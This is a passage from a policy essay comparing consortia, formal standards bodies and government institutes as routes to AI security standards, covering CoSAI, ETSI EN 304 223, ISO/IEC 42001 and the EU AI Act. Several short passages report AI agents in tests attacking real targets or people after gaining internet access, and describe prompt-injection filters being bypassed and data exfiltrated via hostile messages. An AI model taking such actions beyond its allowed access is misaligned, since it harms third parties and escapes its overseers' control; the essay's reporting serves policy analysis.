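Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the companies that matter most to SAFE, did not join at the start. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The two disclosures that best illustrate the need for SAFE thus came from companies outside the alliance, and its reporting duties would not have covered them. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out because he worried that people would turn open-weight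 models into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models instead.

### Whether sponsors steer the agenda

Critics of consortia can point to the companies that fund them. Google assembled CoSAI, announced the project's first three workstreams and donated its Secure AI Framework to it. A Google employee also co-chairs the board. If CoSAI's advice follows Google's framework, Google will have less to change than its competitors.

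Open drafting partly guards against sponsors shaping advice to favour their own products. Google's donation gave other companies a free text to start from, and anyone can read what CoSAI does with it, propose changes or publish a rival version. A sponsor that inserted self-serving advice would have to do so in front of competitors on the board. CoSAI has also brought OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance onto its steering committee, where they discuss its technical plans.

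Anyone can correct a paragraph, but outsiders have less influence over the choice of topics because they can't make sponsors fund a workstream. None of CoSAI's four workstreams is devoted to protecting model weights from theft, although its incident response framework covers theft as one threat among several. The reason may be innocent, since few companies have weights that a foreign state would try to steal, and the leading developers can discuss the problem in the Frontier Model Forum. Still, the amount of guidance CoSAI publishes on a subject is not a reliable measure of the danger.

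The Open Secure AI Alliance met the same criticism within weeks. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group, and welcomed its move to the foundation. Techzine likewise describes the move as a way to keep one vendor from steering the alliance.

New governance can stop Nvidia from deciding alone, but it does not change the premise that members accepted when they joined, that open models are essential to security. That premise may be right, and the Hugging Face incident supports it. It also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run such models, and the alliance itself says that capable open models extend competition to chips and applications. Companies that doubted the premise, like Anthropic, had a reason to stay away, so the alliance's members are a poor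 sample of industry opinion on it.

### Overlapping groups and MOSAIC

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) set out in 2024 to make guidance less fragmented, but it has since become more fragmented. CoSAI is separate from the similarly named Open Secure AI Alliance, AI Alliance, and CSAI Foundation, which the Cloud Security Alliance spun off in March 2026. OWASP alone has two AI projects that write guidance, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project.

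This weakens the main argument for open consortia. Cedar can download all the documents for free, but it has to decide which to follow, with fewer specialists than the large companies that wrote them. According to OWASP's *MOSAIC*, some teams combine incompatible approaches, while others give up and "rely on hope". It gives no count of either group, but the people making the complaint write such guidance themselves and have little reason to exaggerate the confusion it causes.

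MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) is their attempt at a remedy. It began on 21 April 2026, at an invitation-only meeting in the Washington area organised by the OWASP AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding participants: CoSAI, NIST, SANS, the two OWASP projects, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They agreed to coordinate through GitHub, stay fully independent and avoid creating more committees. In May, the initiative's founder told OWASP's board that OWASP would host the repository (van der Veer, 2026).

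The participants' modest first aims were a map showing which group covers what and agreed definitions of basic terms. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* described the work on definitions as in progress and set 1 August 2026 as the date for a final charter. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* (2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that works on open-source software security, also joined in November. This is useful because the Open Secure AI Alliance builds on the foundation's work, so MOSAIC now has a link to the alliance.

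So far, MOSAIC has mainly brought the right groups together and given them a way to talk. An engineer at Cedar can't tell from those steps whether to begin with CoSAI's guidance on agents or OWASP's. Common definitions would help, and NIST's draft vocabulary of attacks could supply some of them. But when two groups give conflicting advice, MOSAIC can't make either change it, because the participants kept their independence as a condition of taking part. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* also lists alignment with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, among the next steps. That committee has formal procedures for settling disagreements over a text, which MOSAIC's founders chose to do without.

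## The case for formal standards bodies

A formal standards body would give Cedar one document instead of the conflicting guides that MOSAIC has no power to reconcile. Supporters admit the document may be less up to date, but argue that a small company mainly needs to know what its customers and regulators will accept.

Supporters of formal standards bodies also consider their procedure fairer. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national standards organisation, and a company can't get a vote by paying for a board seat, as CoSAI's premier sponsors can. The process may still be hard to follow from outside. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more transparency about how standards bodies write the EU's AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

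A finished standard has a fixed text, so a bank that names version 2.1.1 of ETSI's standard in a contract knows the wording won't change before the contract ends. Consortia can number their releases too, but governments are less used to relying on those releases. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on suitable international standards where they exist, so a company that follows such a standard has a better chance of meeting several countries' rules at once.

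In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post for Britain's DSIT, Hall expects companies to cite ETSI's standard in their internal policies, purchasing and supplier requirements, and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. These were hopes, since her department wrote the code of practice behind the standard and she wrote before ETSI adopted it. Certification would add a check by someone other than the seller. A hospital can't inspect every supplier's AI systems, but it can ask for a certificate from an assessor who has examined the supplier.

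### How a formal standard is made

At ISO and IEC, the voters are national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). A standard goes through six steps.

1. A national organisation or a committee proposes the work. The countries that participate in the committee vote on whether to start, and several of them must also name experts to do it.
2. The experts write a draft in a working group. They may work for companies, universities or governments, but they are supposed to give their own technical judgement.
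3. The committee circulates the draft. National organisations collect comments at home and send them in, and the committee has to respond to them.
4. National organisations vote on a revised draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, it holds another ballot.
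5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and countries may adopt it as a national one.
6. Within five years, national organisations vote on whether to keep the standard, revise it or withdraw it.

Under these rules, a text has consensus when no important group maintains its opposition on a matter of substance. One company can't block a text, but a large group of companies or countries can, and the experts often broaden the wording until the group drops its objection.

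Companies have a more direct role at ETSI because they can join it themselves. ETSI (2025) reported more than 900 members from 62 countries, including companies, universities and public bodies, when it announced the AI security specification. Members' representatives draft a text in a technical committee, which can approve a technical specification itself. To make the text a European Standard, ETSI must submit it to the national standards organisations, which consult people in their countries and then vote. An Alder engineer could therefore help write and approve the specification, but Alder would have no vote on the European Standard.

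### From government guidelines to a European Standard

ETSI's AI security standard, EN 304 223, began as advice from governments. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and cyber agencies in other countries endorsed them. The guidelines covered design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

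The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted from May to August 2024 on a draft code of practice for AI cyber security with 12 principles. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. The government chose ETSI to develop the global standard because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

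The final code came out in January 2025 with a 13th principle, on retiring a system or passing it to a new owner. The government also renamed one of the groups with duties under the code from "data controllers" to "data custodians", because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law.

ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025, with the 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones. The national ballot that followed gave other European countries their first formal say. In the earlier British consultation, only 7% of the organisations that gave a location were in Europe outside the UK. In Britain, BSI and the AI Standards Hub gathered views on the draft, including at an online session in November. Once ETSI had published the European Standard in December, national bodies had to withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. A company that sells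 in several of these countries should therefore not face conflicting national standards.

The standard follows an AI system through five phases.

| Phase | Principles | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Staff awareness, design for security, threat assessment, human responsibility | Assess the security risks when deciding whether to create a system |
| Secure development | Protection of assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Test every model for security before releasing it |
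| Secure deployment | Communication with users | Tell users where and how the system will use and store their data |
| Secure maintenance | Updates, monitoring | Log what users and the system do |
| Secure end of life | Disposal of data and models | Securely delete the data and configuration details of a retired model |

Each principle lists the groups mainly responsible for it. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it, and data custodians control the data. One company may be all three. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for any company that claims to follow it, and "should" marks a recommendation.

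Much of the practical knowledge behind the standard came from outside formal standards bodies. ETSI directs readers to the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of the 13 principles, and to company documents such as Google's Secure AI Framework and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails under some of them. Companies can follow the standard without reading any of these, but the references show that ETSI's committee and the British government could draw on a good deal of work that companies and open groups had already published.

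Under one requirement, for example, developers "shall document" the origin of public training data, how they collected it and its role in the model. A further recommendation is that the record include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose Alder trains a model on ten million web pages. Its collection software records each page's address and when it copied the page, and Alder keeps a list of which pages went into which model. Months later, a researcher reports that an attacker controlled one of the pages from 3 to 9 March. If Alder finds that it copied the page on 1 March, the attack did not reach its model that way, but if the date was 5 March, Alder knows which models to test and perhaps retrain.

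Alder can show that it complies by giving an assessor the log, a description of how it collects data, and the list that connects pages to models. The assessor might pick a few hundred pages from the training set and check that each one has an entry. ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess systems against the standard.

Because the requirement uses the word "should", Alder could argue that a much rougher record meets it, such as one that names only the public archive from which it took the pages. With that record, Alder couldn't answer the researcher's question. Even the full record doesn't prevent poisoning, but it makes it possible to find the damage afterwards.

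### ISO/IEC 42001 and the international work on security

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to control its work on AI. The standard covers security along with many other concerns, such as fairness and effects on society.

A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, and decides what to do about them. It compares its decisions with 38 controls in an annex, on matters such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of a system. It may leave out a control if it records a reason. After that, it has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results,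 and correct any problems.

If Cedar followed ISO/IEC 42001, it would need a process that could identify the risk of hostile instructions in a document taking over its agents, and a record of what it decided to do. The standard would not specify which permissions to remove. Cedar could make a poor choice, document it well and still pass an audit. A certificate is therefore better evidence that a company has a working process than that its product is secure. But a process can remain useful as attacks change, because a company that reviews its risks regularly has an occasion to deal with an attack that nobody had heard of in 2023.

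Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The sheet reports that SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. None of the major standards it names is chiefly about security, but several come close, including work on testing AI systems and on the data that an AI incident report should contain.

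This is partly because a different joint committee of ISO and IEC, SC 27, handles information security. Its main AI security project is ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on threats to AI systems. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard written jointly by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, still cited ISO/IEC 27090 as a draft in May 2026. Once ISO/IEC 27090 is final, it will give companies advice but no requirements for an assessor to check.

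### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, following a standard can shift the burden of proving compliance. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act leaves open most of the detail of how to do this, which a harmonised standard is meant to supply.

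The European Commission first asks the standards organisations for a text. Its officials attend meetings as observers but don't draft. The Commission explained to the Ombudsman that it then checks the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as moving the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to disprove compliance.

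Suppose Cedar sells software that ranks job applicants, and the Official Journal cites a cybersecurity standard. If Cedar follows the standard, a regulator who doubts the software's security has to show that it breaks the law. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so Cedar may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough. The presumption that Cedar complies with the law covers only the requirements the standard addresses, so following a cybersecurity standard gives Cedar no protection if the regulator objects to the quality of its training data.

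EN 304 223 does not have this effect, even though it is a European Standard. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports only one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

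A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give the presumption either. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. A company that operates worldwide may therefore need to follow both, which weakens the claim that formal standards spare companies from meeting different rules in different places.

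The cybersecurity standard for the Act, prEN 18282, is still a draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards organisation DIN, dates the start of work to October 2024. The public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282*. In October, the Parliament's briefing still listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as under development, so nobody can yet use prEN 18282 to gain the presumption.

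A formal vote normally comes next, but CEN and CENELEC may skip it. Under emergency measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a delayed AI standard can go straight to publication if the enquiry has a positive result. The committee then addresses the enquiry comments in the next version. National bodies still take part in the enquiry, but a real mistake found at that stage may still be published. Skipping the vote therefore gives up part of what supporters value in the procedure. The Commission would still have to review the text before citing it. The first of the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, so some time remains.

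The draft is more specific than ETSI's standard. For data poisoning, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to an attack, repairing the damage, and limiting the consequences. Further clauses cover testing a system's resistance to poisoning and documenting the results. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may use another, but must justify the choice in its technical documentation.

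The draft is also limited to weaknesses specific to AI, and providers are expected to look elsewhere for conventional cybersecurity. If an employee copied model weights from a company server, that would mostly be a conventional security problem, so the draft would be of limited help against one of the threats that worry frontier developers most.

### Whether the texts are too general for frontier systems

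Industry criticised the British code for lack of detail before it reached ETSI. The trade association techUK, which has more than 1,000 member companies, broadly supported the draft's principles in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). But its members agreed that the text was not mature enough for an international standard. They said it lacked practical material such as case studies, and that much of it repeated general good practice in security or governance. Most contributors saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, and to add AI-specific rules only where those standards fell short.

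techUK also objected that the draft contained requirements, which in its view belong in a standard and not in a code of practice. The draft was thus too demanding for a code and too vague for a standard. This was a natural result of the government's plan, which used one text for both purposes.

Many other respondents wanted more detail. When asked whether the draft had enough to improve the security of AI systems, 45% said yes, 32% said no and the rest didn't know. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half. It then commissioned a separate implementation guide instead of adding further layers of detail to the code, which it did not want to make prescriptive. ETSI did the same, with its own guide alongside the standard. This division of work is sensible because a committee can add a new example to a guide without asking every country to vote on the standard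 again, but it also leaves the most useful advice in a document that nobody has to follow.

ETSI's final text addresses some of techUK's comments on the draft but not others. One member had asked what the cryptographic hashes in the draft were for, and the standard now explains that they let others verify the authenticity of a model's components. Members had also called several provisions burdensome. Two of these, on listing attackers' motives and on letting users opt out of added functions, are not in the standard. Others remain in some form, including those on keeping an audit trail, documenting security-relevant details and supporting users during an incident. techUK also complained that the draft told developers to treat a "major" update as a new model without defining "major", and the standard still doesn't define it.

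techUK was writing about AI systems in general, but the criticism applies with more force to frontier developers. Only one provision in ETSI's standard mentions model weights. It says that where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". A company that expects foreign spies to target its weights will already agree with this. It needs to know how many people should have access, how to watch them, and what equipment would stop a determined insider, and the standard gives no specific answers.

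The rule limiting an AI system to the permissions it needs has a similar weakness. An agent that answers a user's email needs to read messages from strangers and send replies. Alder could give its agent only those permissions, assess the risk as the rule requires, and still lose a customer's private data to a hostile message.

EU standards do not fill the gap. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, which include frontier developers' large language models. It refers those developers to a code of practice, which does not give the presumption of conformity.

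Defenders of ETSI's standard can reply that it was meant as a baseline, not a description of the best possible security, and that most organisations that build or use AI are far from that level. A hospital that has no list of its AI systems, keeps no logs and has never tested a model before using it would gain a great deal from the standard. techUK's response supports this view, perhaps unintentionally, since it says that members already do more than many of the draft's proposals ask. When the British government published the code, it also planned separate, binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems.

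General wording can even be an advantage, because it may cover technology the drafters never considered. ETSI's standard doesn't mention MCP, but it requires developers and operators to review their access controls and find suitable ways to secure their interfaces, models and data. An operator that took this seriously would have had to ask who could call its MCP server. That might have made many of the servers that offered tools without authentication safer.

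This is a good reply for organisations like the hospital, but it means accepting that frontier developers have to look elsewhere for much of what they need. It also depends on the organisations with the weakest security following the baseline. Some of techUK's members doubted that a voluntary code had "enough teeth" to influence them, and hoped that future regulation of AI models would include its main principles.

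## The case for settling practice first and standardising later

Companies could use both peer collaboration and formal standards, at different stages. On this view, engineers at companies and technical institutes work out how to handle a new problem, and formal bodies write a standard once the answer has stopped changing. A frontier developer worried about a determined insider would turn to its peers, while a hospital that has never logged what its AI systems do would follow a standard.

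Roberts and Ziosi make the most developed argument for this division, drawing on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Their case study was fairness in large language models, so their findings need some testing before anyone applies them to security.

### What the experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi sought as wide a range of views as possible, interviewing people who write standards in formal bodies, people in competing groups such as consortia, and people in government and business who use the results. They included the last two groups because people who write standards have an interest in producing more of them. One interviewee remarked that some standards writers see every problem as a nail for ISO to hammer. A sample chosen this way is good for identifying problems, but it can't show how common each opinion is. ISO helped pay for the research with a grant, although the conclusion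 is not favourable to ISO.

The interviewees credited the main international bodies with a strong reputation among governments and industry, robust procedures, broad international membership and a record of influential standards. They also described four problems.

One problem with formal standards was low adoption. Some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, but interviewees called it an exception. Consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose as standards, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification might encourage adoption, but developers change language models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value.

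Another was that fairness involves values, while standards committees are supposed to settle disagreements on technical grounds. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer may be discriminating if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

Participation was uneven. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some large technology companies placed experts on several national committees, which gave them influence despite the rule of one vote per country. Other important companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

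The last problem was speed. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and efforts to include more people had slowed the work further because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should leave "leading-edge" issues, where methods are still changing, to consortia and government institutes. Formal bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, which are better understood, and write standards for processes and management. They contrast AI with shipping containers. A manufacturer can build and test a container from a standard that gives its dimensions and required strength. An AI standard can require a developer to test a model, but the developer still needs up-to-date tests, which might come from an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks, such as MLCommons.

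They also considered speeding up the formal bodies, but rejected this because it could weaken the consensus procedures that give standards their authority and would probably still leave the bodies slower than consortia.

### From fairness to security

Disagreements over values mostly disappear in security. No government wants its companies' model weights stolen, so delegates should find it easier to agree on a goal. Some differences remain, such as over how closely an employer may watch its staff, but they are narrower than disagreements about what fairness means.

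A standards committee without AI developers is a bigger problem for security than for fairness. A university researcher can test a public model for bias without help from the company that made it. But a few companies hold much of the knowledge about protecting weights or containing an unreleased model, so a committee without them would have to guess.

Security practice may also go out of date faster, since attackers study defences and change their methods. But much of AI security is not new. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* describes a mix of old and new methods, in which ordinary information security policies and physical security are as necessary for frontier AI as for other software. Formal bodies have published standards on these subjects for decades. AI security therefore includes both leading-edge and trailing-edge issues, and a single practice often involves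 both.

A good example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on what to do when highly capable agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Any experienced security team would recognise these stages, which draw on NIST's existing guidance, but the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. For instance, one practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. A formal body could standardise that step today, but it would be unwise to specify how to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

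### The AI Security Institute's plan

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted much the same sequence for frontier developers. On 22 September 2026, the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI published its part of the plan on 12 October.

AISI argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices. Risks now also emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. AISI lists the new practices and controls it considers most urgent and offers to work on them with developers and others. The resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI does not want to impose requirements itself.

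AISI has testing experience and working relationships with companies that a standards committee lacks. It has tested frontier models for three years, and it lists voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its engineers can therefore compare methods that the companies might not show each other. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A company that dislikes the emerging best practice could stop cooperating, so AISI has a reason to avoid asking for anything too expensive.

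### NIST's zero drafts

NIST already writes voluntary guidelines, which *The International AI Standards Landscape* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes from consensus standards. It is trying to shorten the step from practice to standard by preparing "zero drafts", which are texts for a standards body to take over.

NIST launched the pilot in March 2025 after hearing requests to produce AI standards quickly and to involve a much wider range of experts in writing them, two goals that are hard to meet together. NIST first asks the public which topics to choose. It then publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it in response to comments, and submits the result as a proposal to a standards body, whose committee may still change the text. People who cannot spare 18 months to learn how a committee works can comment by email.

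The pilot has two topics. The first is how to describe models and datasets to the public. In July 2026, NIST released a full draft on this, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. The second topic is testing and evaluation, on which NIST has released a detailed outline.

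The first full draft thus took about 16 months, and by the end of July NIST had not submitted anything to a standards body. The pilot was meant to save time in committee, so without a submission nobody can yet say whether it works. Neither topic is specifically about security. The testing draft will offer a general framework and leave out particular methods, much as Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

### How outside text enters a formal body

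A consortium can bring a text to ISO and IEC in several ways. The slowest is liaison, in which the consortium sends experts to committee meetings and comments on drafts but has no vote. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, both have liaisons with the ISO and IEC committees on AI. Roberts and Ziosi found that the national AI institutes had weak links with the formal bodies, which complicates a plan like AISI's.

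The fast track lets a country's standards organisation, or a consortium with the right kind of liaison, submit an existing standard. The committee skips the early drafting, and the countries go almost straight to a vote. A similar route exists for "publicly available specifications". Once ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology approves an outside organisation as a submitter, that organisation can put its own specifications forward for a vote.

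SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, took this last route. Most modern programs consist largely of components that other people wrote. An SPDX file records each component's origin and licence, so when someone finds a flaw in one, an organisation such as a hospital can search its SPDX files to see which of its programs are affected.

The SPDX format for software bills of materials became the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 on 24 August 2021. Companies had developed it together for ten years before then, according to the Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021), and Intel, Microsoft, Siemens and Sony were among those already using it.

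The text changed little during standardisation. The SPDX community prepared version 2.2.1 for this process, mostly by putting version 2.2 into ISO's format. The published standard (ISO/IEC, 2021) still has "SPDX Specification V2.2.1" in its title and includes a clause on complying with the SPDX trademark, which belongs to the Linux Foundation.

The community also kept control of later versions. It released version 2.3 in 2022 and version 3.0 in 2024, while the edition that ISO/IEC published in 2021 is still listed as current. The ISO number gives customers a stable text to cite in contracts, but engineers have to go to the community for the latest features.

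SPDX shows that the sequence can work, but it is largely a compatibility standard, which gave it an advantage that most security practices lack. Wind River, a software company, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that customers had often asked for the same information in their own formats, and that a single format let it do the job better at lower cost. Suppliers therefore had a reason to agree on a format even if no government asked them to. A company that adopts a stricter way of guarding its model weights doesn't reduce paperwork for itself or anyone else.

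### Objections to waiting

The sequence assumes that practice eventually settles, and at the frontier it may not. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to keep updating their safeguards as capabilities advance. AISI's practice changed while it was preparing its plan. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI was ready to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

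There is also little agreement about who should settle practice. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, describes a "cacophony" of efforts by the G7, the EU, the US and the UN, along with calls from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a new American body.

These examples are a good argument against waiting for the whole field to settle, but individual practices can settle much sooner. AISI's three changes are specific to its tests, but the need to restrict and monitor a dangerous program's internet access is long-standing. Institutes in different countries can also agree on some things. The international network AISI belongs to, founded in 2024, completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

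Another worry is that the first companies to develop a practice will decide what the standard says. SPDX passed through the formal process almost unchanged, so the people who controlled the text beforehand made nearly all the important decisions. This did little harm, because many companies had worked on the format and it favoured none of them much. A security practice built around one company's product could do more harm. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast routes increase the risk of corporate capture because the text gets less scrutiny.

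Frontier developers are already writing early terms for a possible standard. In October 2026, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a path towards a self-regulation standard and welcomes much of it. If a formal body later adopts such a standard, companies that had no part in the commitment will have to argue for changes to methods that the signatories already use.

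Starting in a formal committee would not remove this advantage, since large companies can afford to send experts there too. Opening the earlier stage to outsiders, as NIST has done with its zero drafts, would help more, but this is harder for practices that developers want to keep secret from attackers.

Planning to standardise later can also become an excuse for delay. Britain was already planning binding rules for the most powerful developers in January 2025, but in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee praised AISI but warned about relying on companies' goodwill. A company that cooperates voluntarily can withhold a new model from AISI until launch, choose not to report an incident, or carry on when the government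 disagrees about a risk.

Supporters of settling practice first can accept this criticism and keep their main argument. Uncertainty about methods is a fair reason to delay a detailed technical standard, but not every obligation, because a government can impose a duty before anyone agrees on the best way to fulfil it. For example, mandatory incident reporting, which the committee lists among the gaps in Britain's rules, does not require agreement on how to contain agents. It would also help practice settle, since engineers would learn about failures that companies now have little reason to disclose.

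### How to tell when a practice is ready

The case for waiting needs a way to tell when to stop waiting. NIST looks for topics with "a science-backed body of work" and asks for suggestions that are mature enough to standardise. That is a sensible minimum, but it would let in topics that aren't ready. There is a lot of published research on defences against prompt injection, for example, but much of it shows attackers getting past them.

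OASIS applies a more practical test by requiring three statements of use. This works well for a format like SPDX, because three organisations exchanging files successfully shows that the format works. It is a weaker test of a protective practice, because a company that nobody attacks can use a poor defence for years without noticing that it is poor.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all install a filter that screens incoming documents for hostile instructions. After a year all three still use it, which might satisfy OASIS. They then give the design to outside testers, who get past it in an afternoon. If a committee had already required the filter, the bank would now be insisting that its suppliers buy something that doesn't work.

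Suppose the three companies instead stop their agents from sending anything to a new address after reading outside material, unless a person approves. The testers still fool the models, but they can't send the private data to an address of their own. Cedar's product is quite different from Alder's, yet the same rule works in both, and an assessor can check it by trying to break it. The engineers still disagree about which addresses should count as new. A committee could standardise the rule and leave the definition of a new address to a guide.

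## How much slower the formal route is and what the delay buys

Even when a practice is ready to standardise, as the rule about new addresses might be, a committee needs time to agree on the text. Roberts and Ziosi put that time at 18 to 36 months for an ISO standard. The AI security documents of the past two years suggest that formal bodies can work faster than this, and that consortia aren't always faster than formal bodies.

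### Seven documents and their dates

| Document | Channel | Start | Publication | Months | First revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models | Direct partnership | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | Under 3 | One-off report |
| Proposal for SAFE | Consortium | 27 July 2026, launch of the alliance | 4 August 2026, as a draft | Under 1 | No dated revision |
| CoSAI's guidance on MCP security | Consortium | November 2024, release of MCP | January 2026 | 14 at most | Second version in preparation |
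| British code of practice | Government | May 2024, public consultation | January 2025 | 8 | No dated revision |
| ETSI's technical specification | Formal body | May 2024, the same consultation | April 2025 | 11 | After 8 months, as a European Standard |
| ETSI's European Standard, EN 304 223 | Formal body | May 2024, the same consultation | December 2025 | 19 | No dated revision |
| Cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282 | Formal body | October or November 2024, start of the project | Forecast for January 2027 | 26 or 27 | Not yet published |

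The start dates are partly a matter of judgement. ETSI's European Standard took 19 months if counted from the British consultation, 25 from the joint guidelines that British and American cyber agencies published in November 2023, and three from the start of ETSI's approval procedure in September 2025. CoSAI can't have begun its guidance before MCP existed, so the guidance took at most 14 months. SAFE's contributors may have been drafting before the alliance launched. For the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft, two German project pages describing the same work item give different start dates, 2 October and 5 November 2024. iTeh, an online catalogue of standards, lists the draft's publication date as 12 January 2027.

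The two fastest documents do not give finished advice. SAFE is still a proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported test results, mostly about alignment, without recommending a practice for others to follow. Among the documents that do give finished advice, ETSI's specification took 11 months and CoSAI's guidance took up to 14. They covered different subjects, and ETSI started from a government text, but having a formal body write the document did not make companies wait longer for general advice on AI security.

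Companies could read ETSI's advice in the specification from April 2025. ETSI needed a further eight months to put it to a national vote and make it a European Standard. Cedar's engineers could have used the specification at once, but a bank that wanted to cite the same standard in several countries had a reason to wait.

### How late standards moved the AI Act

The standards for the AI Act are much further behind. CEN and CENELEC were due to send the cybersecurity draft to public enquiry by 27 August 2025, according to iTeh, but did so on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went to enquiry only in May. The quality management standard, EN 18286, went to enquiry seven weeks late, on 30 October 2025 instead of 10 September, going by the dates in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025).

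In October 2025, the CEN-CENELEC technical boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The request was part of the same emergency package that lets a standard skip its final vote.

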